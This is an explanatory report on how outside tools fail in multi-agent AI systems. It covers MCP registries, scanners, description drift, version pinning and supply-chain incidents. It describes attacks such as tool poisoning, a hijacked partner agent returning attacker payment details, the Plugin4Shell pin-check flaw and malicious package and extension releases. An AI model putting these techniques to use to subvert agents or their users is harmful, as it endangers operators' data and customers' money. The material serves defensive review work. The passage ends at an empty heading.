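# Reliability and safety of third-party tools in multi-agent AI systems

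## How agents use outside tools and how those tools fail

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a database, editing a file or paying an invoice. The model itself produces only text, and functions outside it, called tools, carry out the actions. Many of these are third-party tools, meaning that someone other than the operator writes, hosts or updates them. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the agent system and chooses its tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a job, and one customer's request may pass through half a dozen third-party tools, each with its own owner and update schedule.

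With agents, it is hard to separate a tool's reliability (whether it works) from its security (whether someone has tampered with it), though engineers often treat them as separate subjects. An outage, a careless update and an attack can all reach the agent in the same way, through text from a supplier.

### Agents and harnesses

A model without tools can only give advice. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the model lists the steps and the user carries them out, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket, and sending the email. The model also has to infer whatever it cannot see.

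The harness is ordinary software that does what a person would otherwise do by hand. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls that the model requests and handles errors. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as the model plus everything around it that lets it act. Testers have reason to take that definition literally. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score for "an agent" is always a score for the harness and model together.

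*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses tools. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. One user message can lead to hundreds of calls. Tool outputs stay in the prompt unless the harness condenses the history to save space, so a bad result from an early call may still be in the prompt many calls later.

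A multi-agent system runs several of these loops. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research product in which one agent plans the work and creates others that search in parallel. An agent or program that plans the work, divides it and passes results between agents is called an orchestrator. Each transfer of a task, a result or a piece of evidence is a handoff. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. Errors can also build up from one handoff to the next.

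### One tool call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through the protocol. The operator's application runs a small component, called a client, for each server it uses.

In the weather example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns an entry for `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool accepts. The schema has one required argument, `location`, a piece of text that the supplier describes as a city name or zip code. The reply also includes a caching hint of 300,000 milliseconds, so the client can reuse the list for five minutes.

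The harness then copies the description and schema into the model's prompt. If the application has connected to several servers, it merges their tool lists into one registry, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, and the model receives a single list of tools from every supplier.

Suppose a user now asks about the weather in New York. The model writes a short structured text that names `get_weather` and gives `location` the value "New York". This text has no effect on the outside world until the harness reads it, works out which server owns the tool and sends the call. The operator's best chance to intervene is before the harness sends the call, when it can check the arguments, ask a person to confirm, or refuse. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call.

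The server runs its code and returns a sentence (New York, 72°F, partly cloudy) with a flag that marks the result as free of errors. The harness appends the sentence to the prompt, and the model continues. The model chose the program based on the supplier's description and now relies on that same supplier's output, without having observed the weather itself.

### Why this is not ordinary software integration

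A programmer who connects a website to a weather service reads the documentation, writes the call and tests it. The call then stays the same until somebody edits the code, so the website runs as before even if the supplier rewrites its documentation.

An agent writes each tool call from scratch. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask which city the user means. The agent can also pick the wrong tool, fill in the wrong arguments, make too few calls, or misread the results.

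How well an agent uses a tool depends largely on the tool's description in the prompt. When Anthropic launched web search for its model Claude, the model needlessly added "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results, and engineers fixed this by improving the tool's description. Anthropic also credits small refinements to tool descriptions with a state-of-the-art score for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. These are one company's anecdotes about older models, with no controlled comparison. Still, if editing a description can improve an agent's performance, it can also harm it, and the supplier's staff usually edit the descriptions of third-party tools.

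MCP allows such edits. The list of tools may change, and a server that supports change notices should send them, but only to clients that have subscribed. Other clients learn of the change when they next fetch the list. Bolin points out that acting on a notice in the middle of a long conversation makes the harness lose its cached computation, which is expensive. A tool definition can also carry annotations, such as a warning that the tool makes destructive changes. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a label that marks a tool as harmless is only the supplier's claim.

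An ordinary program that opens a shopping basket stores the basket's number in a variable. For tools that need memory between calls, the Model Context Protocol's guidance is for the server to return an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must copy into each later call. Anthropic reports that replacing arbitrary identifiers with meaningful names reduced Claude's hallucinations in retrieval tasks, which suggests that models make mistakes with strings like this.

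This flexibility can help an agent recover from errors. If an agent sends a departure date in the past and gets an error saying the date must be in the future, it can correct the date and try again. A fixed program would stop unless its author had planned for that error.

### MCP and the other kinds of outside tool

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Before that, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol* promised that the project's governance would not change. By October 2026 the fund had 305 member organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

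Use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has grown fast. The maintainers' announcement of the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads of the main software kits a month. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds can fetch the same package repeatedly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives a figure closer to actual use, reporting that ChatGPT users generated 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January. Part of the rise is explained by the fact that one request often produces several calls. Preparing for a meeting, for example, may involve a calendar, Slack, email and a document store. The foundation gives no absolute number for January, and it concedes that usage figures cannot show where calls fail.

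Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the operator's application, the host, controls connections, enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. The host does not control the code inside a server, so it matters where that code runs. A local server runs on the operator's own machine, so the operator can keep it at a reviewed version, but it is still a supplier's code running next to the operator's files. In Codex, for example, the sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. A remote server runs on the supplier's machines, where the supplier can replace the code at any time.

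Agents also use outside tools that don't come through MCP. A plugin is a package that adds functions to an application the operator already runs. A hosted API is a service that programs call over a network. If the operator's engineers wrap the API as a tool themselves, they write the description that the model reads, and the supplier controls only how the API behaves. An agent that another company runs is the most opaque of these, because it has its own model, instructions and tools, perhaps from further suppliers, and it can give different answers to the same request.

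| Kind of tool | What the supplier controls | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | The code and descriptions in each release | Which release runs, on what machine, with what permissions |
| Remote MCP server | Code, descriptions, schemas, hosting and the timing of changes | Whether to connect, which tools the model sees, credentials, checks on calls and results |
| Plugin | The contents of the package and any service behind it | Whether to install it, and the version and permissions as far as the application allows |
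| Hosted API with the operator's own wrapper | The service's behaviour and data | The description and schema, credentials, checks on calls and results |
| Another company's agent | Its model, instructions, tools and suppliers | The task and data it receives, and what the system accepts back |

These kinds of tools overlap in practice. For example, a remote MCP server may be a thin layer over a third company's hosted API. The operator then depends on two suppliers but has a contract with only one of them.

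### An invented example: booking a trip

The running example is an invented travel-booking system in which a travel company operates four agents. The planning agent, which is the orchestrator, takes the customer's request and divides the work. The search agent looks for flights through a flight-search API. The booking agent pays through a payment API and arranges rooms by messaging another company's hotel-booking agent. The records agent stores the finished trip in the company's database and uses a plugin to add it to the customer's calendar.

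A customer asks for the cheapest possible trip from Lisbon to Oslo from 12 to 15 March. The planning agent sends the route and dates to the search agent, which calls the flight-search API and returns three offers, each with a fare and an identifier. The planning agent picks the cheapest offer, at €240, and sends its identifier to the booking agent. The booking agent pays for the flight, asks the hotel agent for three nights near the city centre and receives a confirmation in prose. The records agent then logs everything.

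The company's engineers wrote the wrappers for flight search and payment, so they control what the model reads about those two tools. They chose the version of the calendar plugin. They know little about the hotel agent beyond its address and published description.

### Reported and silent failures, and their causes

Most tool failures can be classified by whether the tool signaled the failure or returned a result that looks normal, and by whether the cause was an accident, a legitimate update or an attack.

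Reported failures are easier to handle than unreported ones. MCP has two types of reported failure. A protocol error usually means the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist, but it can also mean a fault in the server. A tool execution error means the tool received a proper request but could not complete it, for example because an API behind it failed or the requested departure date was in the past. Clients should pass execution errors to the model, which can often use them to correct the call. Protocol errors are less useful for this. A payment call that times out is a borderline case, because the harness can detect that no answer came but not whether the payment went through.

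In a silent failure, the tool reports no error. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes with "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. A supplier can publish a schema for its results, and clients should validate results against it, but this mostly checks their format rather than their accuracy. If the schema requires the fare to be a number, a fare of 240 passes even when the real fare is different.

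| Cause | Reported failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The flight-search API returns a "service unavailable" error | The flight-search API returns yesterday's fares from an old cache |
| Honest update | The payment API renames a required field and rejects the old form of the call | The flight-search supplier starts quoting fares without tax |
| Attack | Someone floods the hotel agent with traffic until it returns only errors | Someone takes over the hotel agent, which returns a normal-looking confirmation with the attacker's bank details for the deposit |

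An update can do harm without changing what a tool does. For example, if the calendar plugin's supplier rewords a description, the records agent may start choosing a different function.

The harness can react immediately only to failures it can detect, and the right reaction depends on the cause. Repeating a request makes sense after a brief outage but won't help if the payment provider has renamed a field. If an attacker has taken over the hotel agent, repeating the request gives the attacker another chance. A single result seldom reveals its cause. A fare that comes back €60 too low could result from a stale cache, a new tax rule, or an attacker using the low price as bait.

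Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, separates tool calls that the model gets wrong, by inventing a function or passing invalid arguments, from correct calls that fail because the outside service broke, changed its schema or hit a rate limit. Vinay argues that developers confuse the two, investigating the service when the model wrote a bad call and blaming the model's reasoning when the service was unstable. The paper classifies fifteen failure modes, largely from earlier literature, and does not count how often developers make either mistake.

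A tool failure can easily be mistaken for a model error. In the travel system, for example, a customer complains that the trip to Oslo cost more than another airline's offer. The planning agent correctly compared the two fares it received, but the more expensive one had stopped including tax and so looked cheaper. Someone who sees in the logs that the agent had both offers and chose the more expensive one could conclude that the model cannot compare two prices.

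## Choosing which outside tools to admit

Before an agent can call an outside tool, the operator has to decide whether to admit it. Operators often find candidates in a registry, a public catalogue where suppliers list their MCP servers. Anyone can publish in the official MCP registry, so a listing there is not evidence that anyone has checked the code.

Suppose the travel company wants its booking agent to convert Norwegian hotel prices into euros, and an engineer finds a currency server in the registry. The engineer needs to know who publishes it, what access it needs, what its code does, how well its description matches the code, how reliable it is when tested alone, and whether anyone maintains it. It makes sense to check these in order because the engineer can answer the first four questions by reading, while testing requires running a stranger's program.

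### Who publishes the tool and what access it needs

Registry names give some proof of who published a server. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 71.8% of names were under a GitHub account that the publisher must control, and the rest were under a domain that the registry had verified. Only someone who controls the exchange-rate company's domain can publish under it. But anyone can open a GitHub account with a name similar to the company's, so the engineer should start at the company's website and follow its link to the server.

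The currency server needs access to only one exchange-rate service. It does not need customer records or company files, so a request for either is a reason not to admit it. The supplier's annotations seldom help. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Suppliers annotated either every tool on a server or none.

With or without annotations, the engineer has to check the code and the credentials a server requests to work out what the server can actually access. Some servers pass a user's credential to another service, which then records the server's actions as the user's own. If the server is remote, the supplier also holds that credential on its own machines.

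### What the code does: a census of the registry

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole public MCP registry as of August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, and Kraishan could fetch and scan source code for 14,353 of the servers. The scanner searches source text, without running any code, for 31 patterns in eight classes, such as a server that accepts connections without authentication or a program that builds a command from outside input.

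The scanner flagged 15.2% of servers for at least one problem and 11.1% for at least one high-severity problem. Kraishan then checked a sample of flags by hand, measured the share that were real in each class (the scanner's precision), and multiplied each class's flag rate by that share. For unauthenticated exposure, the precision was 0.71, which lowers the rate from 9.57% of servers to 6.83%. For command injection, in which an attacker slips commands into what the tool runs, the rate falls from 1.06% to 0.18%. Across all high-severity classes, the corrected figure is about 7.6%. This is best read as a lower bound, since the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add problems the scanner missed.

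So the common weakness is a careless default setting. The scanner found no tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description) in any of the 14,353 servers. That is somewhat reassuring about crude attacks, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and its patterns would miss disguised instructions.

### What to conclude from 100 flags

Kraishan labelled 42 flags from each of the seven classes that produced flags. The results differ so much between classes that a reviewer who treats all flags alike will waste a lot of time.

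| Class of flag | Real flags in the sample | Expected real flags per 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | 39 of 42 | 93 | 81–98 |
| Unauthenticated exposure | 30 of 42 | 71 | 56–83 |
| Command injection | 7 of 42 | 17 | 8–31 |
| All seven classes pooled | 165 of 294 | 56 | 50–62 |

An unpinned dependency is a library that the tool uses without specifying an exact version, so a later and possibly broken release can be installed unnoticed. About 93 out of 100 such flags are correct, so the reviewer can accept them without checking and let an automatic rule block the tool until someone pins the version. However, the flag shows only that a version number is missing, and Kraishan rates this class of issue as low severity.

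Out of 100 command-injection flags, about 83 are false alarms. Rejecting every flagged server would exclude mostly sound ones, but ignoring the flags would admit about 17 servers on which an attacker might run commands. A person or a second program has to trace whether outside input reaches the command. That means about six traces for each real problem, which seems worth the effort for a tool that will run next to customer data.

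The pooled 56 is the least useful number in the table because it weights every class equally, although the scanner flagged nine times as many servers for exposure as for command injection. Weighting each class by its number of flagged servers raises the expected figure to about 68 in 100. All of these numbers are based on one person's labels, with undecidable cases counted as false alarms.

Other scanners vary as widely. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw in an isolated machine. The tests confirmed 19% of the reports from Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, 37% of those from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, and 83% of those from the paper's own scanner. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws that the paper's scanner missed. With its filters switched off, the paper's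 scanner found 44 more real flaws, but its precision, the share of reports confirmed, fell to 32%. Buyers who compare scanners by precision alone therefore can't tell how many real flaws each one misses.

A clean scan is even weaker evidence. *After the Party* (2026) examines a registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and code, for the OpenClaw agent. Three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings they had all scanned. In an audited sample, they caught between 22% and 61% of the listings that deserved a flag. Kraishan's own check of unflagged files looks much better, with real issues in only 2 of 120, but it counts single files and only the problems in the scanner's catalogue.

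### Popularity as a shortcut

An engineer without time to read a project's code may look at its stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give it. In Kraishan's data, the rank correlation between stars and scanner findings is practically zero (0.008). But in a statistical model that controls for code size and age, the odds of a high-severity finding fall by 22% for each unit of the logarithm of stars, so a server with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none.

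An engineer never gets to compare servers that differ only in popularity. Popular projects tend to be larger, and larger projects have more findings, partly because patterns have more text to match. High-severity findings were most common in the second-least popular tenth of servers (18.6%) and least common in the most popular tenth (7.5%), with no steady trend in between. The median server has one star, so most candidates have no popularity to judge.

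### How well the description matches the tool

A model chooses tools by their descriptions, so a false description can do harm even if the code has no security flaw. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, they asked a language model whether the description and code agreed and, separately, whether they conflicted. They then had it resolve any inconsistency between its two answers in a third step.

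One study found that 9.93% of the tools it examined had descriptions inconsistent with their code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. The most common fault was a description that listed functions missing from the code. For example, a "weather" tool fetched exchange rates, a trading tool placed an order without the user approval its description said it would request, and a converter described as local uploaded the user's PDF to an outside service.

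In hand checks of 400 tools, the checker's precision was 96%. Five of the 200 tools it had passed were inconsistent, which would mean nearly 400 missed cases among the roughly 15,000 it passed overall. The true share of inconsistent tools is therefore probably nearer 11 or 12%. Just 8% of servers account for 60% of the cases, so one false description is a good reason to read all the others on the same server.

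Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for a wider range of defects, including descriptions that are merely unhelpful. They collected 10,831 servers in March 2025, used gpt-4o-mini, an older small OpenAI model, to compare descriptions with code, and sorted the problems into 18 types. Repeated tool names were the most common, at 7,894 cases or about 73% of the servers. Many developers evidently choose the same generic names, such as `read_file`. The next most common problems were confusing explanations of what a tool does (3,572), wrong meanings for arguments (3,449) and missing descriptions of what the tool returns (3,093).

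To see whether such defects matter, Wang and colleagues wrote good and poor descriptions for the same code and gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 requests. A clear description of the tool's purpose raised its selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%, and an accurate one raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%. Conciseness added only 1.5 percentage points. They also took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model picked the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

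The server's own share before the rewrite would have been a better comparison than that 20%, and the experiment measured selection but not whether the task then succeeded. Newer models may also be less affected by the wording. Still, the code in each group stayed the same throughout, so a supplier can apparently win far more calls by improving the text alone. A reviewer should therefore not treat an agent's choice of a tool as evidence that the tool is good.

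### How reliable the tool is when tested alone

Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, separate a tool's faults from the model's, much as Vinay does. Intrinsic tool accuracy measures whether the tool returns correct and stable results when called correctly. Tool-use accuracy measures whether the agent picks the right tool and fills in the right arguments. If a currency server returns last month's rate for a correct request, the tool is at fault, and a better model won't help. Replacing the server won't help if the agent asks for Swedish kronor instead of Norwegian kroner.

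The engineer can measure the tool's own accuracy by sending fixed requests straight to the server, without the model, and comparing the replies with known answers. For currency conversion, the engineer would check results for a few dozen amounts and dates against published rates, and also send some requests that should fail, such as one for a currency that doesn't exist.

OpenTools, an open-source toolbox by Dang and colleagues, has a routine for vetting submitted tools. Programs first scan a tool's source code, without running it, for embedded passwords, network access and similar risks. A language model may summarise the findings for the contributor, but it isn't given the raw code or any credentials. A human maintainer then runs the functional tests on selected tools and decides whether to accept them. The record distinguishes "failed", "blocked" and "not run", so a test that wasn't run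 can't be mistaken for a pass. After a tool is accepted, its test cases are kept for later versions.

Many candidate tools fail before they can be evaluated. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the registry's locally run npm packages (npm is the main catalogue for JavaScript code) and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 48.8% started and answered, while 37.5% did not and 13.3% needed credentials. A few more might have worked on a second attempt. For remote servers, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 41.6% of one set of confirmed servers were absent three days later.

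None of the 2,766 tools on the servers that did start had a fatal schema error, so checking that schemas are valid will screen out almost nothing. Testing how the tools behave is a better use of the time. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 19 issues in which a tool existed in the code but never reached the client in usable form, and 18 in the handling of responses, some of which were too long for the model's prompt. The engineer should therefore confirm that every advertised tool appears in the client's tool list, and then request the largest result that each tool can return.

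### Whether anyone maintains it

Recent activity is a poor guide to a server's safety. The median repository in Kraishan's census had been updated 16 days before the snapshot, and servers updated in the past 180 days had no fewer findings than stale ones. Servers whose owners had archived the project had about 50% higher odds of a high-severity finding. The census also found 2,548 servers that pointed to a repository that no longer existed, which is reason enough to reject them.

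A server's version history is more informative. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Between versions, 51.1% changed their advertised description, packages or network address, and 40.6% changed the meaning or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases (4.2%), a server moved its remote address to a different host under the same registry name. The protocol doesn't notify existing users of such a move. Most of these moves were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

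These percentages leave out servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, the 51.1% becomes 21%. That fits Bharti's record of the registry over 89 days in spring and summer 2026. In that record, 75.2% of the servers observed at least ten times never changed their entry, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Most of the silent changes were only rewritten descriptions, which Kraishan counts as silent by definition.

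The model does not read the rewritten text. Bharti notes that the registry's description is at most 100 characters long and that the registry stores no tool definitions. A supplier could therefore rewrite every tool's instructions without either study detecting it, so both probably understate the changes that matter most to an agent.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding (odds ratio 2.96). Kraishan suggests that careless development explains both, which would make a messy version history a warning sign that is easy to check without access to the code. New servers also change the most. Bharti found that entries changed 3 to 5.5 times as often in their first week as in their tenth. If the travel company can wait two months before admitting a new currency server, its review of the server will probably stay valid for longer.

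### Registry, curated list, own wrapper or no tool

The operator can take a tool from the open registry, take one from a list that someone else has vetted, write a wrapper around the service in-house, or do without.

| Choice | What the operator gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open registry | The widest choice and no code to write | A full review of every candidate, including the many that never start |
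| Curated list | Someone else's first round of checks | Fewer tools, and dependence on the curator's standards and speed |
| In-house wrapper | Control of the code, description and schema | Engineers' time to write it and to repair it whenever the service changes |
| No tool | No supplier to review, watch or replace | Work that people must do by hand, or answers from the model's memory |

A curated list does not remove the need to test tools. Afsar ran the same start-up test on a hand-picked list of reference and popular servers, and 66.7% started, compared with 48.8% of the random sample. The list had only 24 servers, so chance could account for much of the gap. Keeping a list current also takes the curator a lot of work. Bharti estimates that rechecking every description in a registry of 19,000 servers once a week takes about 2,700 checks a day, while rechecking only descriptions that have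 changed takes about 39. The second method misses changes in a tool's behaviour that leave its description the same. An operator who relies on a list should find out which of these methods the curator uses, if either.

An in-house wrapper lets the operator give the agent one narrow function instead of a supplier's whole set. The outside service can still fail or change, so the wrapper needs upkeep, some of which AI can now do. In *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), a repair agent fixed 34 of 60 faults in MCP software at the first attempt. It also produced a patch in 24 of the 26 failures, so the operator still needs tests that can reject a plausible but wrong repair.

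Leaving a tool out deserves more thought than it usually gets, because a tool can make an agent worse. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) reports that automatic access to MCP tools lowered accuracy by 9.5% on average across six models, though those models are now old. Dang and colleagues gave the same agents two different toolboxes and averaged their scores over 15 benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 73.5 with no tools. In one agent design, it scored 71.1 with an existing toolbox and 75.8 with the other, OpenTools.

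Dang and colleagues attribute the gain to the quality of their tools, but OpenTools also had 42 tools while the other toolbox had 13, so the gain may come from wider coverage. The benefit also depends heavily on the task. On GAIA-Text, a benchmark of assistant tasks that call for outside information, gpt-5-mini scored 21.4 without tools. In another agent design, it scored 52.0 with the smaller toolbox and 55.9 with OpenTools. On the scientific questions, that same design scored slightly lower with either toolbox than the model did alone.

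Currency conversion needs outside information, because a model that answers from memory will give an old rate, but it takes only one request to one service. Writing a short wrapper around a published rate feed would probably be less work for the travel company than reviewing a third party's server and monitoring it for changes. The company still has to do the full review for the hotel-booking agent, because it could not rebuild another firm's inventory and contracts.

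## Installing exactly the version that was reviewed

A review covers only the files that the reviewer read. If an engineer at the travel company reads the calendar plugin's code on Monday and the records agent loads different code on Thursday, the company is running a plugin that nobody there has checked, even if the settings look the same on both days. The usual remedy is pinning, which fixes a tool to the exact version reviewed so that the system does not pick up later versions automatically. A pin often covers less than the operator thinks, because a tool contains much more than the code its supplier wrote.

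### What the operator can fix

A configuration that gives only a package's name, or the name with the label "latest", fetches the supplier's most recent release. Adding a version number selects one release, but the operator still relies on the host not to change that release's files. The npm registry does not allow a package to reuse a version number, but other sources offer less protection. The owner of a code repository can move a version label to different code, and an intruder on a download server can swap the files.

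An installer can detect such swaps by recalculating the content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files that changes if even one character does. Git, the system most suppliers use to store code, identifies each saved snapshot, called a commit, by a hash that is usually 40 characters long. A matching hash shows only that the files haven't changed since the review, so they may still contain flaws the reviewer missed.

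Much of a tool's code comes from other people's libraries. Suppliers tend to declare these loosely, for example as "version 2 or later", and let the installer pick the exact version. A lock file lists the exact version of every library, including the libraries that those libraries need. It can also list their hashes, but it has no effect if the installer doesn't use it.

| What the operator fixes | What can still change |
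|---|---|
| Package name | Everything, with each new release |
| Version number | The files stored under that number, and the libraries |
| Hash of the tool's own files | The libraries |
| Lock file with a hash for every library | The operating system and the settings |
| Container image, identified by its hash | The settings, and anything the program downloads after it starts |
| Configuration | The code, and any outside service that the tool calls |
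| Address of a remote service | All of the supplier's code, at any time |

A container image packages a program with its libraries and parts of an operating system. Rebuilding an image from the same recipe can bring in new libraries, so the company should keep the finished image as well as the recipe. Configuration needs the same care as code. If someone changes the address where the calendar plugin sends its entries, customers' travel dates go somewhere else even though every hash still matches.

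The travel company can do very little of this for the hotel-booking agent. It can fix the address it connects to and keep a copy of the agent's published description to compare with later ones. Some API suppliers let callers name a dated version of the interface, which keeps the argument names stable but leaves the supplier free to change the code behind it. The travel company has no files to hash, so it cannot check for such changes directly.

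### Plugin4Shell: a pin that four agents did not check

In September 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw in four widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that can pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. According to AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned commit but did not check that the files they received came from it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different files, and the agent would still record a successful install of the pinned commit.

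The agents do not compare the downloaded commit with the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line that checks which commit is on disk and stops unless it matches. Each agent needs this fix because the agent installs the plugin, while the marketplace only publishes the pin. A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting plugins from fewer code hosts, but AIR Security points out that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

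Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR Security's account of the vendors' responses with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Response | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Release notes with no mention of the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR Security verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin commits |
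| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Documentation describing pinned installs as safe from later repository changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | A move of consumer users to a successor in June |

An attacker must first control the plugin's repository, which could happen through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of owner. Sakis (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell* that the victim doesn't have to click anything if automatic updates are on. AIR Security has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that neither was affected. But the Codex changelog supports its central claim.

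Digital Matters adds that, as of 18 September, none of the vendors had published an advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier many companies use to track known flaws. A company that relied on its vulnerability scanner would probably have received no alert. Operators can protect themselves without waiting for a vendor by hashing the installed files and comparing the result with the hash from the review. They have to do this before the plugin runs, and again after each reinstallation.

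### Corelight's tests: pinned servers with changing libraries

Even when an installer enforces the pin on a tool, the libraries it depends on can change. In the lab of the network security company Corelight, James Lagermann found that one MCP server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of libraries in five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release and nobody edited it (Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*). Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit itself.

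The workstation's coding assistants used uvx, a launcher that fetches and starts a Python package according to one line in the settings. For every server, that line named an exact release or commit. One community server's project included a lock file with hashes, but uvx ignored it and used the looser list of declared dependencies. Whenever uvx rebuilt that server's environment, it chose versions of roughly 60 packages again from PyPI, the public Python package index.

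An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, usually from a stored copy rather than rebuilding it, but the store still held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days. If rebuilds come every 48 hours and an attacker's version of a library stays online for six hours, the workstation has about a one-in-eight chance of installing it, assuming the timing is random and the server's declared dependencies allow that version. The servers on this workstation also made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a malicious library would have had considerable access.

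Lagermann then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and the lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched libraries from a public registry at every launch, install or image build. An operator can therefore follow the supplier's instructions exactly and still run libraries that nobody reviewed. The result does not mean that two-thirds of all servers change from day to day, because the 35 were not a random sample and a server that fetches libraries only when someone installs it is much less exposed than one that does so at every launch.

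As a remedy, Corelight pinned each of five servers to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly without the launcher, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their lists of installed packages always matched those from the first day. This is expected when nothing reinstalls the software, but it shows that the method works in ordinary use. A package list would not reveal an edited file under an unchanged version number, so a stricter check would also compare file hashes.

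### Two hostile releases

The libraries in Corelight's lab changed through ordinary releases. In two other cases, someone published a harmful version on purpose.

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, had begun sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. A single line added in version 1.0.16 caused this, after 15 versions without it. Postmark said that it had not published the package and that an outsider had used its name. Users had little reason to suspect anything because their emails still arrived as normal.

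Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 or earlier would have kept out the harmful code in version 1.0.16. Anyone who requested the package without specifying a version could have received the new version at the next install. If a company first installed the package at version 1.0.16, pinning it would only have kept the harmful code in place. Checking the publisher would have protected both existing and new users, since an engineer who started from Postmark's own website would have had no reason to trust this package.

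That check would not have helped in the second case, because the named publisher had done nothing wrong. Cursor makes an AI code editor with a marketplace for extensions. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, on 29 October 2026 the marketplace offered a maliciously modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, affecting at most 5,000 users. The extension collected details about each computer and tried to enable remote login. The login step would fail on most machines because the attacker's code contained errors and needed administrator rights.

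Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks, and that Fireworks exposed. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying the attacker later used a second stolen credential to place the false copies directly on the cache that served the marketplace. Cursor found no evidence of harm to Anthropic's official distribution.

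The false copy was labelled version 2.1.313, and the Japanese edition of Cursor's notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists 2.1.312. A user who had pinned an earlier version and turned off automatic updates would have been safe. Pinning either of the listed versions would not have protected someone who downloaded the extension that morning. Checking the download against the hash of a copy Anthropic had released would have protected them, but a hash taken from the marketplace during those hours would have matched the attacker's file.

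Returning to an earlier version afterwards was not enough either. Cursor warned that the extension left scripts that keep running after a user uninstalls it, and told affected users to replace any credentials the machine could reach.

### What pinning costs

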